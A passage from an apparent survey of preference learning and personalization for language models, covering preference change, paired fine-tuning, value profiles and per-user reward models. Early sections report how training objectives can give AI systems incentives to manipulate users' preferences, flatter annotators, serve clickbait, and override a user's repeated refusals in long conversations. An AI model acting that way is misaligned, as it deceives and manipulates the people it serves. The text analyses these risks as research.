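When the user rates each step, the system loses reward once by changing the user's preferences, then gains reward for the rest of the interaction. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the user's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then every optimal strategy over a long enough period causes the change. This doesn't require a separate objective to manipulate users, because a user who is easier to satisfy yields more reward.

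Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that step | Rewards making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores any objection the user had before changing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock the user in, or leave them unhappy later |
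| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on improving the user's preferences beyond their natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at that step, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
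| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could reach, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Maximizing initial reward can still give a system an incentive to influence people, although it seems to remove it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best strategy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he loses interest. The system can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximizes his initial reward persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he is unhappy.

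Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, because doing so brings a reward only after three steps. But it also removes the incentive to avoid clickbait, which brings a reward immediately and loses the user's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximize clicks over time. They compare final reward to RLHF, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. These matches are loose, and they also list RLHF under myopic reward. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it does. The objectives fail even though the examples assume that the system knows exactly how the user's preferences will change. Real systems don't know this, but choosing a target would be difficult even with perfect measurement.

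A model trained once on a fixed set of comparisons can do little to influence the preferences it learns. It can influence them when developers deploy it, collect new choices from its users and train it again. Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not correct this influence, because a user whose preferences the model has changed will sincerely ask for more of the same. Following a user's latest preference is therefore riskier when the model helped to produce it.

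There is less evidence about real users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization. Everyone in the study used a model, so it cannot show how the participants would have changed without one.

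### How long conversations shift what a model infers

A model's estimate of what a user wants can also change when the user's preference hasn't. Yao (2026) proposes an explanation in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, which distinguishes the literal content of a message from what the system infers the user wants. In this account, each reply reflects such an inference and stays in the conversation, where it influences the next inference. As the conversation grows, the system relies more on its earlier inferences and less on the latest message.

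Yao gives the example of an exhausted office worker who has until morning to write a report explaining a mistake to a manager. The worker says several times that they don't want to write it. Earlier messages show how much the job matters to them, so the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. Finally it cites the worker's continued chatting as evidence that they want to finish. Yao calls this intention override and argues that corrections can slow the drift but can't reverse it unless the conversation ends or the system clears its context.

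Yao bases this account on argument and personal observation of long conversations, and acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested it. The account also assumes that systems select whichever reply will keep the user talking, which Yao infers from how such products make money. The only formal result it draws on is a simulation of the user's inferences, not the system's, in which a flattering chatbot leads a perfectly rational user into false beliefs.

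Experiments support part of the account. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that long, real-world contexts often make models mirror their users more, though the effect differs between forms of mirroring. The claim that drift only grows is more doubtful. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier turns, 90% of which had the same answer. The effect of these turns on the models' judgments did not grow with their number. The models were making yes-or-no judgments rather than guessing a user's wishes, so the question is still open. Until it is settled, a developer can repeat an important question in a fresh conversation, which contains none of the model's earlier guesses.

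### What choices can't show, and what asking adds

All of these targets require some idea of why the preference changed, and Keswani and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem by showing that changing the story in an example can reverse our verdict even when the mathematics stays the same. If the example involved exercise, which Bob dislikes until he gets used to it, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would welcome the same influence.

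Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a version of the objection. They model a user who repeatedly picks among several options and gradually favours the ones that seem to succeed. A biased user registers a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that truly succeeds at rate $\mu$ then appears to succeed at rate

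$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

If the user notices every success but mistakes half the failures for successes, options that work 40% and 80% of the time seem to work 70% and 90% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options do work 70% and 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can only guess which user they are watching, however long the record. The theorem covers a fixed bias, not fatigue, but Maria's developer has a similar problem because a tired person and one whose preferences have settled can make the same choices.

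Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can help distinguish biased users from unbiased ones. People with confirmation bias discount the failures of an option they already trust. If the system makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, but a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. The researchers consider this far too disruptive for real users and say that developers should never fabricate outcomes. The test also cannot detect some fixed biases.

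Asking Maria why she changed is not a reliable way to find out, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps and often justified a choice they hadn't made. One praised the swapped-in text as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

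However, the participants had no stake in these responses and may barely have preferred one to the other. Wu cites earlier work in which people noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the subject was their own moral or political attitudes. Maria's explanation is therefore worth more if she cares about kidney allocation than if she is clicking through a survey. Asking her is also risky because, as Kanwal and Tran point out, questions help to form the preferences they measure. For example, people favour a medical treatment more if they hear its survival rate than if they hear its death rate.

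Confirming a change of preference takes less self-knowledge than explaining it. Maria can answer "Should the model stop counting dependents?" by deciding what she wants now, even if she doesn't know what changed her. People seem to welcome such questions. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) found that when a preference was uncertain, most people preferred an assistant that asked, confirmed or hedged, whereas models mostly acted on the old preference.

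If Maria is tired, she might still say yes just to finish, so the timing matters. The developer could wait a few days and then start a short session with some of her original comparisons. The dependents should start to count again in her choices if fatigue caused the narrowing, but not if her view has settled. This is also an intervention, but it is harmless and doesn't depend on her memory or her explanation.

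### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the preference has really changed, recent data should carry more weight. Developers usually do this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a comparison's training weight for each step of its age. Discounting is appropriate if Maria's view has settled, but harmful if she is tired, because it gives more weight to the answers she gave while tired. It would also reinforce a change that the model itself had caused. To look for such changes, a developer can keep a random group of users on an older version of the model and compare how their preferences change with how those of users on the new version do.

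Noise calls for training that allows for mistakes. Suppose people record the wrong choice with a known probability $\varepsilon$, below one half. If $\ell(A \succ B)$ is the ordinary loss for a record in which A won, the developer can replace it with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The second term subtracts what the mistakes contribute, so the average of this corrected loss equals the average loss on error-free data. The correction gives the wrong result if the developer treats a change of preference as noise. For the user who chose A seventy times and then B thirty times, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.3 makes the corrected share of choices for A $(0.7-0.3)/(1-0.6)$, or 100%. The model would then be trained to predict that this user always prefers A, even though they have switched to B.

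Real mistakes also cluster on close calls more than the formula assumes. Wu trained reward models on data with 30% of the labels reversed. When the reversals fell on the closest pairs, one model's preferences flipped on 40% of comparisons, compared with 23% when they fell on the clearest pairs. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss this kind of damage, since randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

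If a person's preference is still unsettled, there is not yet a stable target for reweighting or noise correction to recover. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving such people more cases to judge and training on the preferences they eventually form. Some people may instead prefer to weigh every case afresh. For them, the developer can use their current preferences and show them where their answers conflict. Until it is clear which kind of person the user is, Kanwal and Tran would have the system keep the user's options open, for instance by offering both answers.

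## Training one model to answer for both sides of a value conflict

Offering both answers is easier with a model that can argue for either side when told which one the user favours. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train such a model, called Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT). PFT includes a preference description in every training example, which restores some of the information that pooled training removes.

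### How paired training works

The training data consists of conflicting pairs. Suppose someone with a secure job gets an offer from a start-up that may fail within a year or make its early staff rich. Option A is to join the start-up and option B is to stay. One conflicting pair would then be:

| Scenario | Preference description | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up offer | "takes risks" | A |
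| The start-up offer | "avoids risk" | B |

For each example, the loss is the one used in SFT, called cross-entropy: $\ell(x,p,y) = -\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x,p)$, where $x$ is the scenario, $p$ the preference description and $y$ the answer. It is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer, and grows as the model gives that answer less probability. PFT adds the losses for the two sides, with a weight $\lambda$ on each:

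$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PFT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_+\,\ell(x,p^+,y^+) + \lambda_-\,\ell(x,p^-,y^-)\big]$$

Suppose both weights are 1, and the model gives A a probability of 60% whichever description it reads. Its loss is 0.51 on the risk-taking example and 0.92 on the risk-averse one, or 1.43 in total. A model that ignores the description can get the total no lower than 1.39, which it reaches by giving each option 50%. A model that uses the description to give the right answer a probability of 90% on both sides has a total loss of 0.21.

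A model trained on only one side of the conflict doesn't need to use the person's description. If every example pairs the description "takes risks" with a bold answer, the model can reduce its loss to almost nothing by recommending the bold option to everyone.

The same reasoning suggests that the exact loss weights shouldn't matter much, because a model that uses the description can reduce both losses together. Wang and colleagues varied these weights when training their smallest model. Accuracy was poor when either weight was 0, but even a small weight considerably improved accuracy on its side. Equal weights of 1 worked best on the stricter of their two multiple-choice tests.

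PFT updates the model on both sides at once. It calculates each example's gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights, and takes one step along the weighted sum of the gradients. If it took a separate step for each example, the first would slightly change the second, so the result would depend on the order. But this effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate, which was 0.00005, so it should be small unless the loss curves very sharply.

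Ordinary SFT on the same pairs is almost the same procedure as PFT. With equal weights, the total PFT loss over a set of pairs equals the total SFT loss over their examples. The only mathematical difference is that PFT always puts both halves of a pair in the same update. SFT also averages gradients over a batch, which has 16 examples in the published settings. In a shuffled dataset with equal numbers from each side, a batch of that size would come entirely from one side only about once in 33,000 updates.

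### Earlier models with adjustable preferences

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced more than 20,000 synthetic preference comparisons. Each context is paired with another that reverses the preference between the same two responses, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than guess.

One of the baselines for PFT also comes from 2024. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, add a tag to the prompt that sets a target score for a quality, such as 5 out of 5 for helpfulness. Training has two stages. In the first, SFT teaches the model to write responses that match their tags. The second stage is DPO, in which the winning response is the one with the higher value of

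$$R = \sum_i \omega_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|q_i - c_i| & \text{if the tag sets a target } c_i \text{ for quality } i,\\ q_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $q_i$ is the response's score on quality $i$, $\omega_i$ is how much that quality counts, and $\lambda_i$ is how strictly to enforce a target. The formula rewards responses that are close to the user's targets and score highly on the qualities for which the user set no target.

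Guo and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, with GPT-4 scoring responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The tags changed the model's behaviour. With tags for maximum helpfulness and honesty, the model explained how to hide money from the police. When the researchers added a tag for maximum harmlessness, it recommended legal tax planning instead.

The evidence that tags reduce the trade-off between the three qualities is weaker. The overall score of 7.69 combines the best result for each quality, and each comes from a different tag. With any one tag, the average was 6.26, 6.71 or 5.92, while a staged version of DPO trained on the same data reached 6.71 without tags. Helpfulness scored 7.11 with the helpfulness tag but only 4.09 with the harmlessness tag. So users can choose which quality to favour, but doing so still lowers the scores for the others.

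### The Value Conflict Dilemma dataset

Such tags apply to qualities that most people want. Wang and colleagues needed conflicts in which reasonable people take opposite sides, so they built the Value Conflict Dilemma (VCD) dataset. It has 4,652 items on four dimensions: risk-taking or risk aversion, competition or collaboration, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuitive or analytical decisions.

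The researchers used GPT-4o to write the items, asking for realistic decisions from everyday or professional life with two to five options each. Every option had to be reasonable and labeled with the side it reflects, and the question could not name the preference. No item comes from a real user, so the dataset doesn't record lasting disagreements between people or anyone changing their mind.

Annotators checked the labels on 200 scenarios. They agreed with more than 98% of the labels and with one another 97% of the time, and they confirmed that nearly every option belonged to only one side. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the annotators saw each label before judging it. The results still suggest that the labels are accurate and the two sides distinct, but such clear-cut items are also easy. Real choices often mix several values, and people waver over them.

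The dataset supports three tests, each of which gives the model a preference description. In the pick-one test, the model must choose an option that fits the description. In the select-all test, it must find every option that fits. It gets partial credit for an incomplete list and no credit if it includes an option from the other side. In the open-ended test, it writes its own advice without seeing any options, and another model scores how well the advice fits the description. The paper sometimes calls these "human evaluation scores", but people reviewed only a sample of them and found 83% of that sample reasonable.

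### How much comes from the data and how much from the method

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models with low-rank adapters on about 1,000 examples. They compared PFT with SFT, DPO and controllable preference optimization, each trained on one side alone and on both sides. The table shows pick-one accuracy on VCD, averaged over requests for either side.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
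|---|---|---|---|
| None, description in the prompt only | 55.91% | 66.00% | 51.88% |
| SFT on the + side | 60.30% | 64.54% | 79.26% |
| SFT on the − side | 59.65% | 57.41% | 77.45% |
| DPO on the + side | 60.12% | 67.53% | 78.51% |
| DPO on the − side | 53.58% | 56.53% | 84.41% |
| SFT on both sides | 79.63% | 59.82% | 86.62% |
| DPO on both sides | 75.85% | 73.32% | 87.01% |
| Controllable preference optimization on both sides | 79.80% | 64.28% | 86.80% |
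| PFT | 85.07% | 74.96% | 88.88% |

Most of the improvement on the 3B model came from the paired data. SFT on both sides beat the better of the two one-sided SFT models by 19 points, and PFT added another 5. The one-sided models failed in the way we would expect from the loss. After SFT on the + side, the 3B model correctly answered 85% of requests for that side and 35% of requests for the other.

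On Llama, paired data added 7 points to SFT, and PFT added 2 more. Paired data also improved DPO on all three models, by 16, 6 and 3 points.

With the 7B model, PFT beat SFT on the same pairs by 15 points. The two procedures are mathematically almost the same, so a gap this large probably reflects some other difference between the runs. The SFT result also looks wrong, because after training on both sides, the model did worse on each than it had before any training.

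One possible source of PFT's gains is written reasoning. An appendix describes training on explanations written by ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, but doesn't make clear whether the SFT baseline was trained on them too. Accuracy was about the same whichever model wrote the explanations, and the paper concludes that PFT's gains don't come from imitating a particular model. That comparison doesn't show how accurate PFT would be without any explanations. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to say how much accuracy varies by chance.

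In the fairest comparison, against the best alternative that had both sides, PFT leads by 5.3, 1.6 and 1.9 points, a consistent but small margin. PFT did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, no model's average score fell by more than 1.3 points, though Llama lost 2.2 points after training on one dimension.

A developer could also keep the two one-sided SFT models and use whichever matches the request. When each is scored only on its own side, this arrangement gets 85.5%, 75.4% and 91.2% on the pick-one test for the three base models, slightly better than PFT in each case. On the select-all test, PFT beat it by 5 to 13 points. So for picking a single answer, PFT's advantage is that the developer stores and serves one model instead of two, which matters more as the number of values grows.

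Developers may be able to get both sides of a value conflict with less compute. *Geometry of Values* (2026) takes the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights and subtracts the part that comes from learning to follow instructions. Developers can add the resulting "preference vector" to the weights to favour one value, or subtract it to favour the opposite value. In most cases on a 3B model, this method kept at least 96% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

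### Checking the headline results

The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper gives three headline numbers, and each looks weaker next to the results tables.

The "up to 96.67%" accuracy comes from Llama on a second dataset, the Behavioral Question Datasets, not from VCD. SFT on both sides scored the same there, with identical accuracy on each side. The scores for SFT, DPO and PFT move in steps of 0.67 points, which is consistent with a test of 150 questions, so small differences represent only a few answers. The dataset is also an odd test of personal values, because one of its three dimensions asks the model either to be accurate or to "hallucinate a lot".

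The abstract also gives 8.69 as the highest score for open-ended answers, but DPO on both sides scores 8.93 in the same column of the table.

The third number is a "44.76% improvement" over one-sided models in matching a user's preferences. In the tables, 44.76% is PFT's accuracy on the select-all test with the 3B model. The best one-sided model scored 28.02% on that test, so the improvement was about 17 percentage points.

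Some printed averages don't match the numbers they summarize. For DPO on both sides, the 3B model's select-all scores were 41.13% and 39.62%, which average 40.38%, but the table has 35.17%. Correcting this cuts PFT's lead over DPO on that test from 9.6 points to 4.4. Another error favours contrastive activation addition, a competing method that changes a model's activations but not its weights. Its printed average for the 3B model on the second dataset is 69.18%, almost level with PFT, but the entries average about 59%.

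The paper concludes that this competitor brings little or no improvement. That holds for the 7B model, where it lowered accuracy on VCD, but on Llama it raised accuracy from 52% to about 77%.

PFT's open-ended scores also rose unevenly. They rose by 1.0 to 1.2 points on the ten-point scale for the side that includes risk-taking and competition, but by 0.3 points or less for the cautious, collaborative side, because the untrained models already scored above 8 there. Multiple-choice results may not predict what a model will write. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, models shifted from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal values such as autonomy when they answered freely instead of choosing from a list.

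### Whether the theory favours the method

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that PFT should handle preferences it never saw in training. They treat each preference description as a point in space and call the ones used in training anchors. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{p} R(p) \;\le\; \max_i \hat R(p_i) + L_p\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

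The left side is the model's expected loss on the preference it handles worst. On the right, $\hat R(p_i)$ is the average loss on $n$ examples for anchor $i$, and $M$ is the number of anchors. The distance $\varepsilon$ is the farthest any preference can be from its nearest anchor. The sensitivity $L_p$ is the most that the loss on a fixed answer can change per unit of distance between descriptions.

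The paper argues that training on pairs reduces both $\varepsilon$ and $L_p$. The claim about $\varepsilon$ is reasonable compared with one-sided training, since two opposite anchors cover more ground than one. But SFT on the same pairs has the same anchors, and therefore the same $\varepsilon$, $M$ and $n$. Any advantage of PFT over SFT would have to come from a better fit or a smaller $L_p$, and the paper doesn't measure $L_p$.

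A model that switches well must have a large $L_p$. The model that gives the right answer to the start-up question 90% of the time on both sides has a loss on answer A of 0.11 when the description is "takes risks" and 2.30 when it is "avoids risk". $L_p$ must therefore be at least 2.2 divided by the distance between the two descriptions. A preference halfway between them is half that distance from either anchor, so the term $L_p\,\varepsilon$ is at least 1.1. The proof assumes that no loss exceeds 1, so a bound of 1.1 rules nothing out. The guarantee weakens as the model switches more reliably, and the term is smallest for a model that ignores the description.

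The proof also depends on the right answers staying roughly the same as the description moves away from an anchor. This requires a further assumption, which is acknowledged in a footnote and defended on the grounds that both sides share the same scenarios. But in a conflicting pair, the right answer flips even though the scenario stays the same.

One of the paper's experiments gives better evidence about unseen preferences. Models trained on one dimension, such as risk, did well on it, but the training transferred little to the other three. Training on all four gave more balanced results. A developer will therefore probably need conflicting pairs for every kind of conflict the model will meet.

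### What "dynamic" means here

Wang and colleagues show that one model can switch sides when its instructions change. They describe the preferences they study as dynamic, giving the example of a cautious person who embraces risk after certain events, but their data has no dates and their tests don't follow anyone over time. They leave long-term tracking and continuous adaptation to future work.

If Maria, the imaginary participant in the kidney experiment, stops caring about dependents, a model trained on suitable pairs could answer for her old view or her new one without retraining. A separate process has to determine which description applies to her now.

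The paper proposes inferring the description from a few of the user's past choices, three in the experiments. The model reads these choices in its prompt, works out which side they favour, and answers the new question accordingly. The results the paper cites for this step compare paired, one-sided and untrained models, so they don't isolate the effect of the three choices.

Three choices are limited evidence of a user's side when people are inconsistent. If a user departs from their usual answer 6% of the time, and their choices otherwise reveal their side, the majority of three choices is wrong about 1% of the time. At 20%, the upper end of what Keswani and colleagues found, it is wrong about 10% of the time. If the user has recently changed their mind, two of the three choices may come from before the change.

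More examples help if the model has been trained to use them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to use example choices in its prompt. Increasing the number of examples from one to 64 raised its accuracy on a standard test by about 10 points overall and by 22 on chat questions. Ordinary reward models given the same examples didn't improve. With enough examples, the trained model also followed reversed preferences, including a preference for harmful or dishonest responses, with up to 89% accuracy. A developer who adds this flexibility has to decide separately which preferences the model may follow.

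### Selecting the values that matter for a question

A single description such as "avoids risk" covers one conflict, but a person holds many values, and only some matter for any given question. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) starts with a broad profile of the user and selects the part relevant to each query.

The profile comes from a 57-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. It measures 19 values, including achievement, tradition, caring and dominance. Each person's scores are relative to their own average, so a negative score marks a value that matters less to them than most. A language model then rates how relevant each value is to the query, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The selection score for value $v$ is the product

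$$s_v = u_v \, r_v,$$

where $u_v$ is the user's score for the value and $r_v$ is its relevance. The system picks the two values with the highest products.

In one of the paper's examples, a user is offered a funded six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors. Accepting would mean leaving three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins who rely on the user's help. The user cares strongly about achievement, self-direction and wealth. The system multiplies the user's score for each value by that value's relevance to the query. If achievement had a score of 1.2 and a relevance of 1, and wealth had a score of 1.5 and a relevance of 0, the products would be 1.2 and 0, so the system would ignore wealth even though the user cares about it more. The system selected achievement and self-direction, and every version that used the user's values recommended the residency. Without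 those values, the model recommended staying at home.

The selected values can influence the answer in three ways. The simplest is a prompt that names and defines them, along with up to two relevant values that the user ranks below their own average. The second, activation steering, adds a direction for each selected value to the model's internal activations as it writes. The third combines low-rank adapters for the two selected values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh train one adapter per value with DPO, on about 137 pairs in which one response strongly expresses the value and the other doesn't. All users share the same 19 adapters, so a new user only has to fill out a questionnaire, and the model needs no further training.

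To test these methods, the researchers had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. They held back 132 for the final evaluation and generated responses to each one for 152 real value profiles, chosen for variety from a representative sample of 959 Americans. Another language model rated how strongly each response expressed each value. The main measure is the Spearman correlation between the user's and the response's rankings of the relevant values. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A separate model scored the logic of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

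| What the model receives | Correlation with the user's values | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
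| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information was almost useless. Selected values worked better than the full profile, and adding adapters to the prompt worked best.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute the advantage over the full profile to selecting the relevant values and contrasting them with less important ones. A further test suggests that most of the advantage came from the contrast. When the researchers removed the lower-priority values from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, nearly the same as the result for the full profile, though the test used half as many responses, so the comparison is approximate. Still, it seems that telling a model what the user is willing to give up matters at least as much as telling it what they want. Conflicting pairs work similarly, because they teach the model what separates two answers to the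 same question.

The ranking was similar on Qwen3-8B, where combining adapters with the prompt again worked best. It scored 0.593, but the prompt alone scored 0.541, so training added much less. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the researchers could test only prompts, the prompt with selected values scored 0.354 and the one with the full profile scored 0.214. A developer whose model already follows instructions well should try the prompt before training 19 adapters.

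Human readers noticed a smaller effect than these correlations suggest. In one study, 51 people used a six-point scale to rate how strongly responses expressed particular values. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised their average rating of those values from 4.44 to 4.62. The study did not test the adapters, which may have a more visible effect. The automatic ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ratings, so they are an informative but noisy measure.

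People also rated the strongest method higher for logic than the automatic judge did, at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.41, and they gave the unmodified model 4.10. Nobody in either study said whether the personalized advice was better or more welcome. The researchers chose to measure consistency with a person's values, but users may not always want advice that leans the way they already do.

Conflicts of this kind are uncommon in opening messages to chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh classified 92 of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat as personal advice, and 23 of those 92 contained a conflict between values. They consider this estimate conservative because conflicts can also emerge later in a conversation or during other tasks.

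### Whose values the model expresses best

The methods didn't serve all users equally well. The next table shows the correlation on Llama for users with different top values.

| User's top value | Nothing about the user | Full profile | Selected values in the prompt | Adapters and selected values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Resources | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
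| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Universal concern | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe values related to power, status and achievement as the hardest to steer towards. Users who hold these values end up with the lowest correlations, but some of them gain more than other users. The best method raised the correlation by 0.45 for users who value dominance and by 0.52 for those who value resources, compared with 0.37 for those who put nature first. The first two groups started slightly below zero. Each group had only eight people, so small differences between groups mean little.

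The method also affected how evenly the model served users. With no personalization, the gap between users who value dominance and those who value nature was 0.28. The full profile raised the average across all users but widened this gap to 0.38, because it barely helped the dominance group. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this. Adapters with selected values narrowed the gap to 0.20.

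The researchers suspect the gap comes from the model's defaults, since developers train models to be cautious and considerate. Other experiments support this. In *Model vs. User* (2026), researchers instructed an assistant and a simulated user to push a conversation towards opposite values. The value the model already favoured won in 39 of 48 cases, whether the assistant or the simulated user was pushing for it.

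Models also differ in how much instructions can change the values they express. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that Phi-4 and Claude 4 shifted little, especially when told to reject a value, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 shifted a lot whether told to adopt or reject one. The developer's choice of base model may therefore affect which users the system can represent, even before it receives any personal data.

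Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat a person's values as stable, and their system uses the same profile until somebody updates it. This assumption is easier to defend for broad values than for individual choices, given how many participants in *PRISM-X* still agreed with their own descriptions after almost two years. If the profile becomes outdated, the user can retake the questionnaire, and the developer doesn't have to retrain anything.

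## Giving different users different reward models

A preference description can capture only tastes that someone has put into words. A developer can instead learn each user's tastes from their choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on PRISM, a dataset whose participants had written their own instructions for a chatbot. Responses that followed these instructions beat ordinary responses 61.9% of the time. Responses based on a reward model fitted to five of the user's choices won 76.7% of the time. A language model judged the responses in place of the participants, so the gap could differ with real people.

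Users can have personal reward models while sharing one language model. The developer can generate several responses, score them with the user's reward model and return the one with the highest score, a technique called best-of-N. Learning the rewards is difficult because most users provide only a few choices. The methods below differ mainly in how much they share between users, and the first shares nothing.

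### One reward model per user

The simplest method trains a separate reward model $r_u$ on each user's own comparisons $D_u$, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\min_{r_u} \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_u} -\ln \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

A separate reward model for each user can represent anyone, however unusual their preferences, but it needs far more data than most people will provide. Shenfeld and colleagues say it usually requires thousands of comparisons. In their experiments, separate models needed about 25 times as many answers per user as a method that shares structure between users.

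The typical failure of a separate reward model for each user is overfitting. If a user happens to choose five responses that all contain a bulleted list, a model trained only on those choices may learn to score lists highly. Data from other users would show that these responses were also the most accurate, but the separate model isn't trained on that data.

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each user a low-rank adapter for the reward model, but all users share one of the adapter's two thin matrices. The shared matrix captures patterns common to many users, which leaves less to learn from each person.

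### A mixture of group models

A developer can also assume that users fall into a few groups and train one reward model per group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this without being told who belongs to which group. The standard objective for such a mixture is

$$\max \sum_u \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_u} \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w) - r_k(x,y_l)\big),$$

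where $\eta_k$ is the share of users in group $k$ and $r_k$ is the group's reward model. The product is the probability of all of a user's choices if that user belongs to group $k$. An algorithm called expectation-maximization alternates between two steps. It estimates which group each user belongs to from how well each reward model predicts their choices, then retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it.

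Separating the groups matters most for small ones. Suppose 10% of users choose A 90% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 20% of the time. The pooled rate is 27%, which is 7 points too high for the majority and 63 points too low for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the minimum error for a group grows with how distinctive its preferences are and with the share of users outside it.

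Placing a new user in a group takes little data. If one group chooses answer A 80% of the time on certain questions and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, a new user who chooses A three times in a row is 64 times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second. Each group still needs enough members to train its reward model.

The method fails for people who don't fit a group. Someone might share one group's taste in humour and another's views on medical advice, but the mixture assigns them to one group for both. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) objects similarly to any method that assumes a group's preferences carry over from one context to another. It adds that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Using more groups helps, but leaves less data for each.

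### Merged model weights

Personalized Soups, a method from 2023, blends language models instead of reward models. The developer trains one model for each of several preferences, such as a preference for expert language or for a friendly style. Each model has its own weights $\theta_j$, and the user's model is their weighted average:

$$\theta_u = \sum_j \alpha_{u,j}\,\theta_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{u,j} = 1$$

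This approach needs no comparisons from the user, who only has to say which preferences apply. Shenfeld and colleagues say its main limitation is that the developer has to define the preferences in advance and users have to know and state their own.

Averaging weights can also produce a model that behaves unlike any of the original models. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ returns the input unchanged both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = b = -1$. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives $a = b = 0$, so the resulting network always returns 0. Averaging works better when all the models start from the same weights and training changes those weights only slightly.

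Later work uses smaller components, such as the single-value adapters that Poole and Jahanbakhsh combine. Researchers have also tried to use people's choices to learn both the preferences and how much weight each one should get for a given user.

### A latent variable for each user

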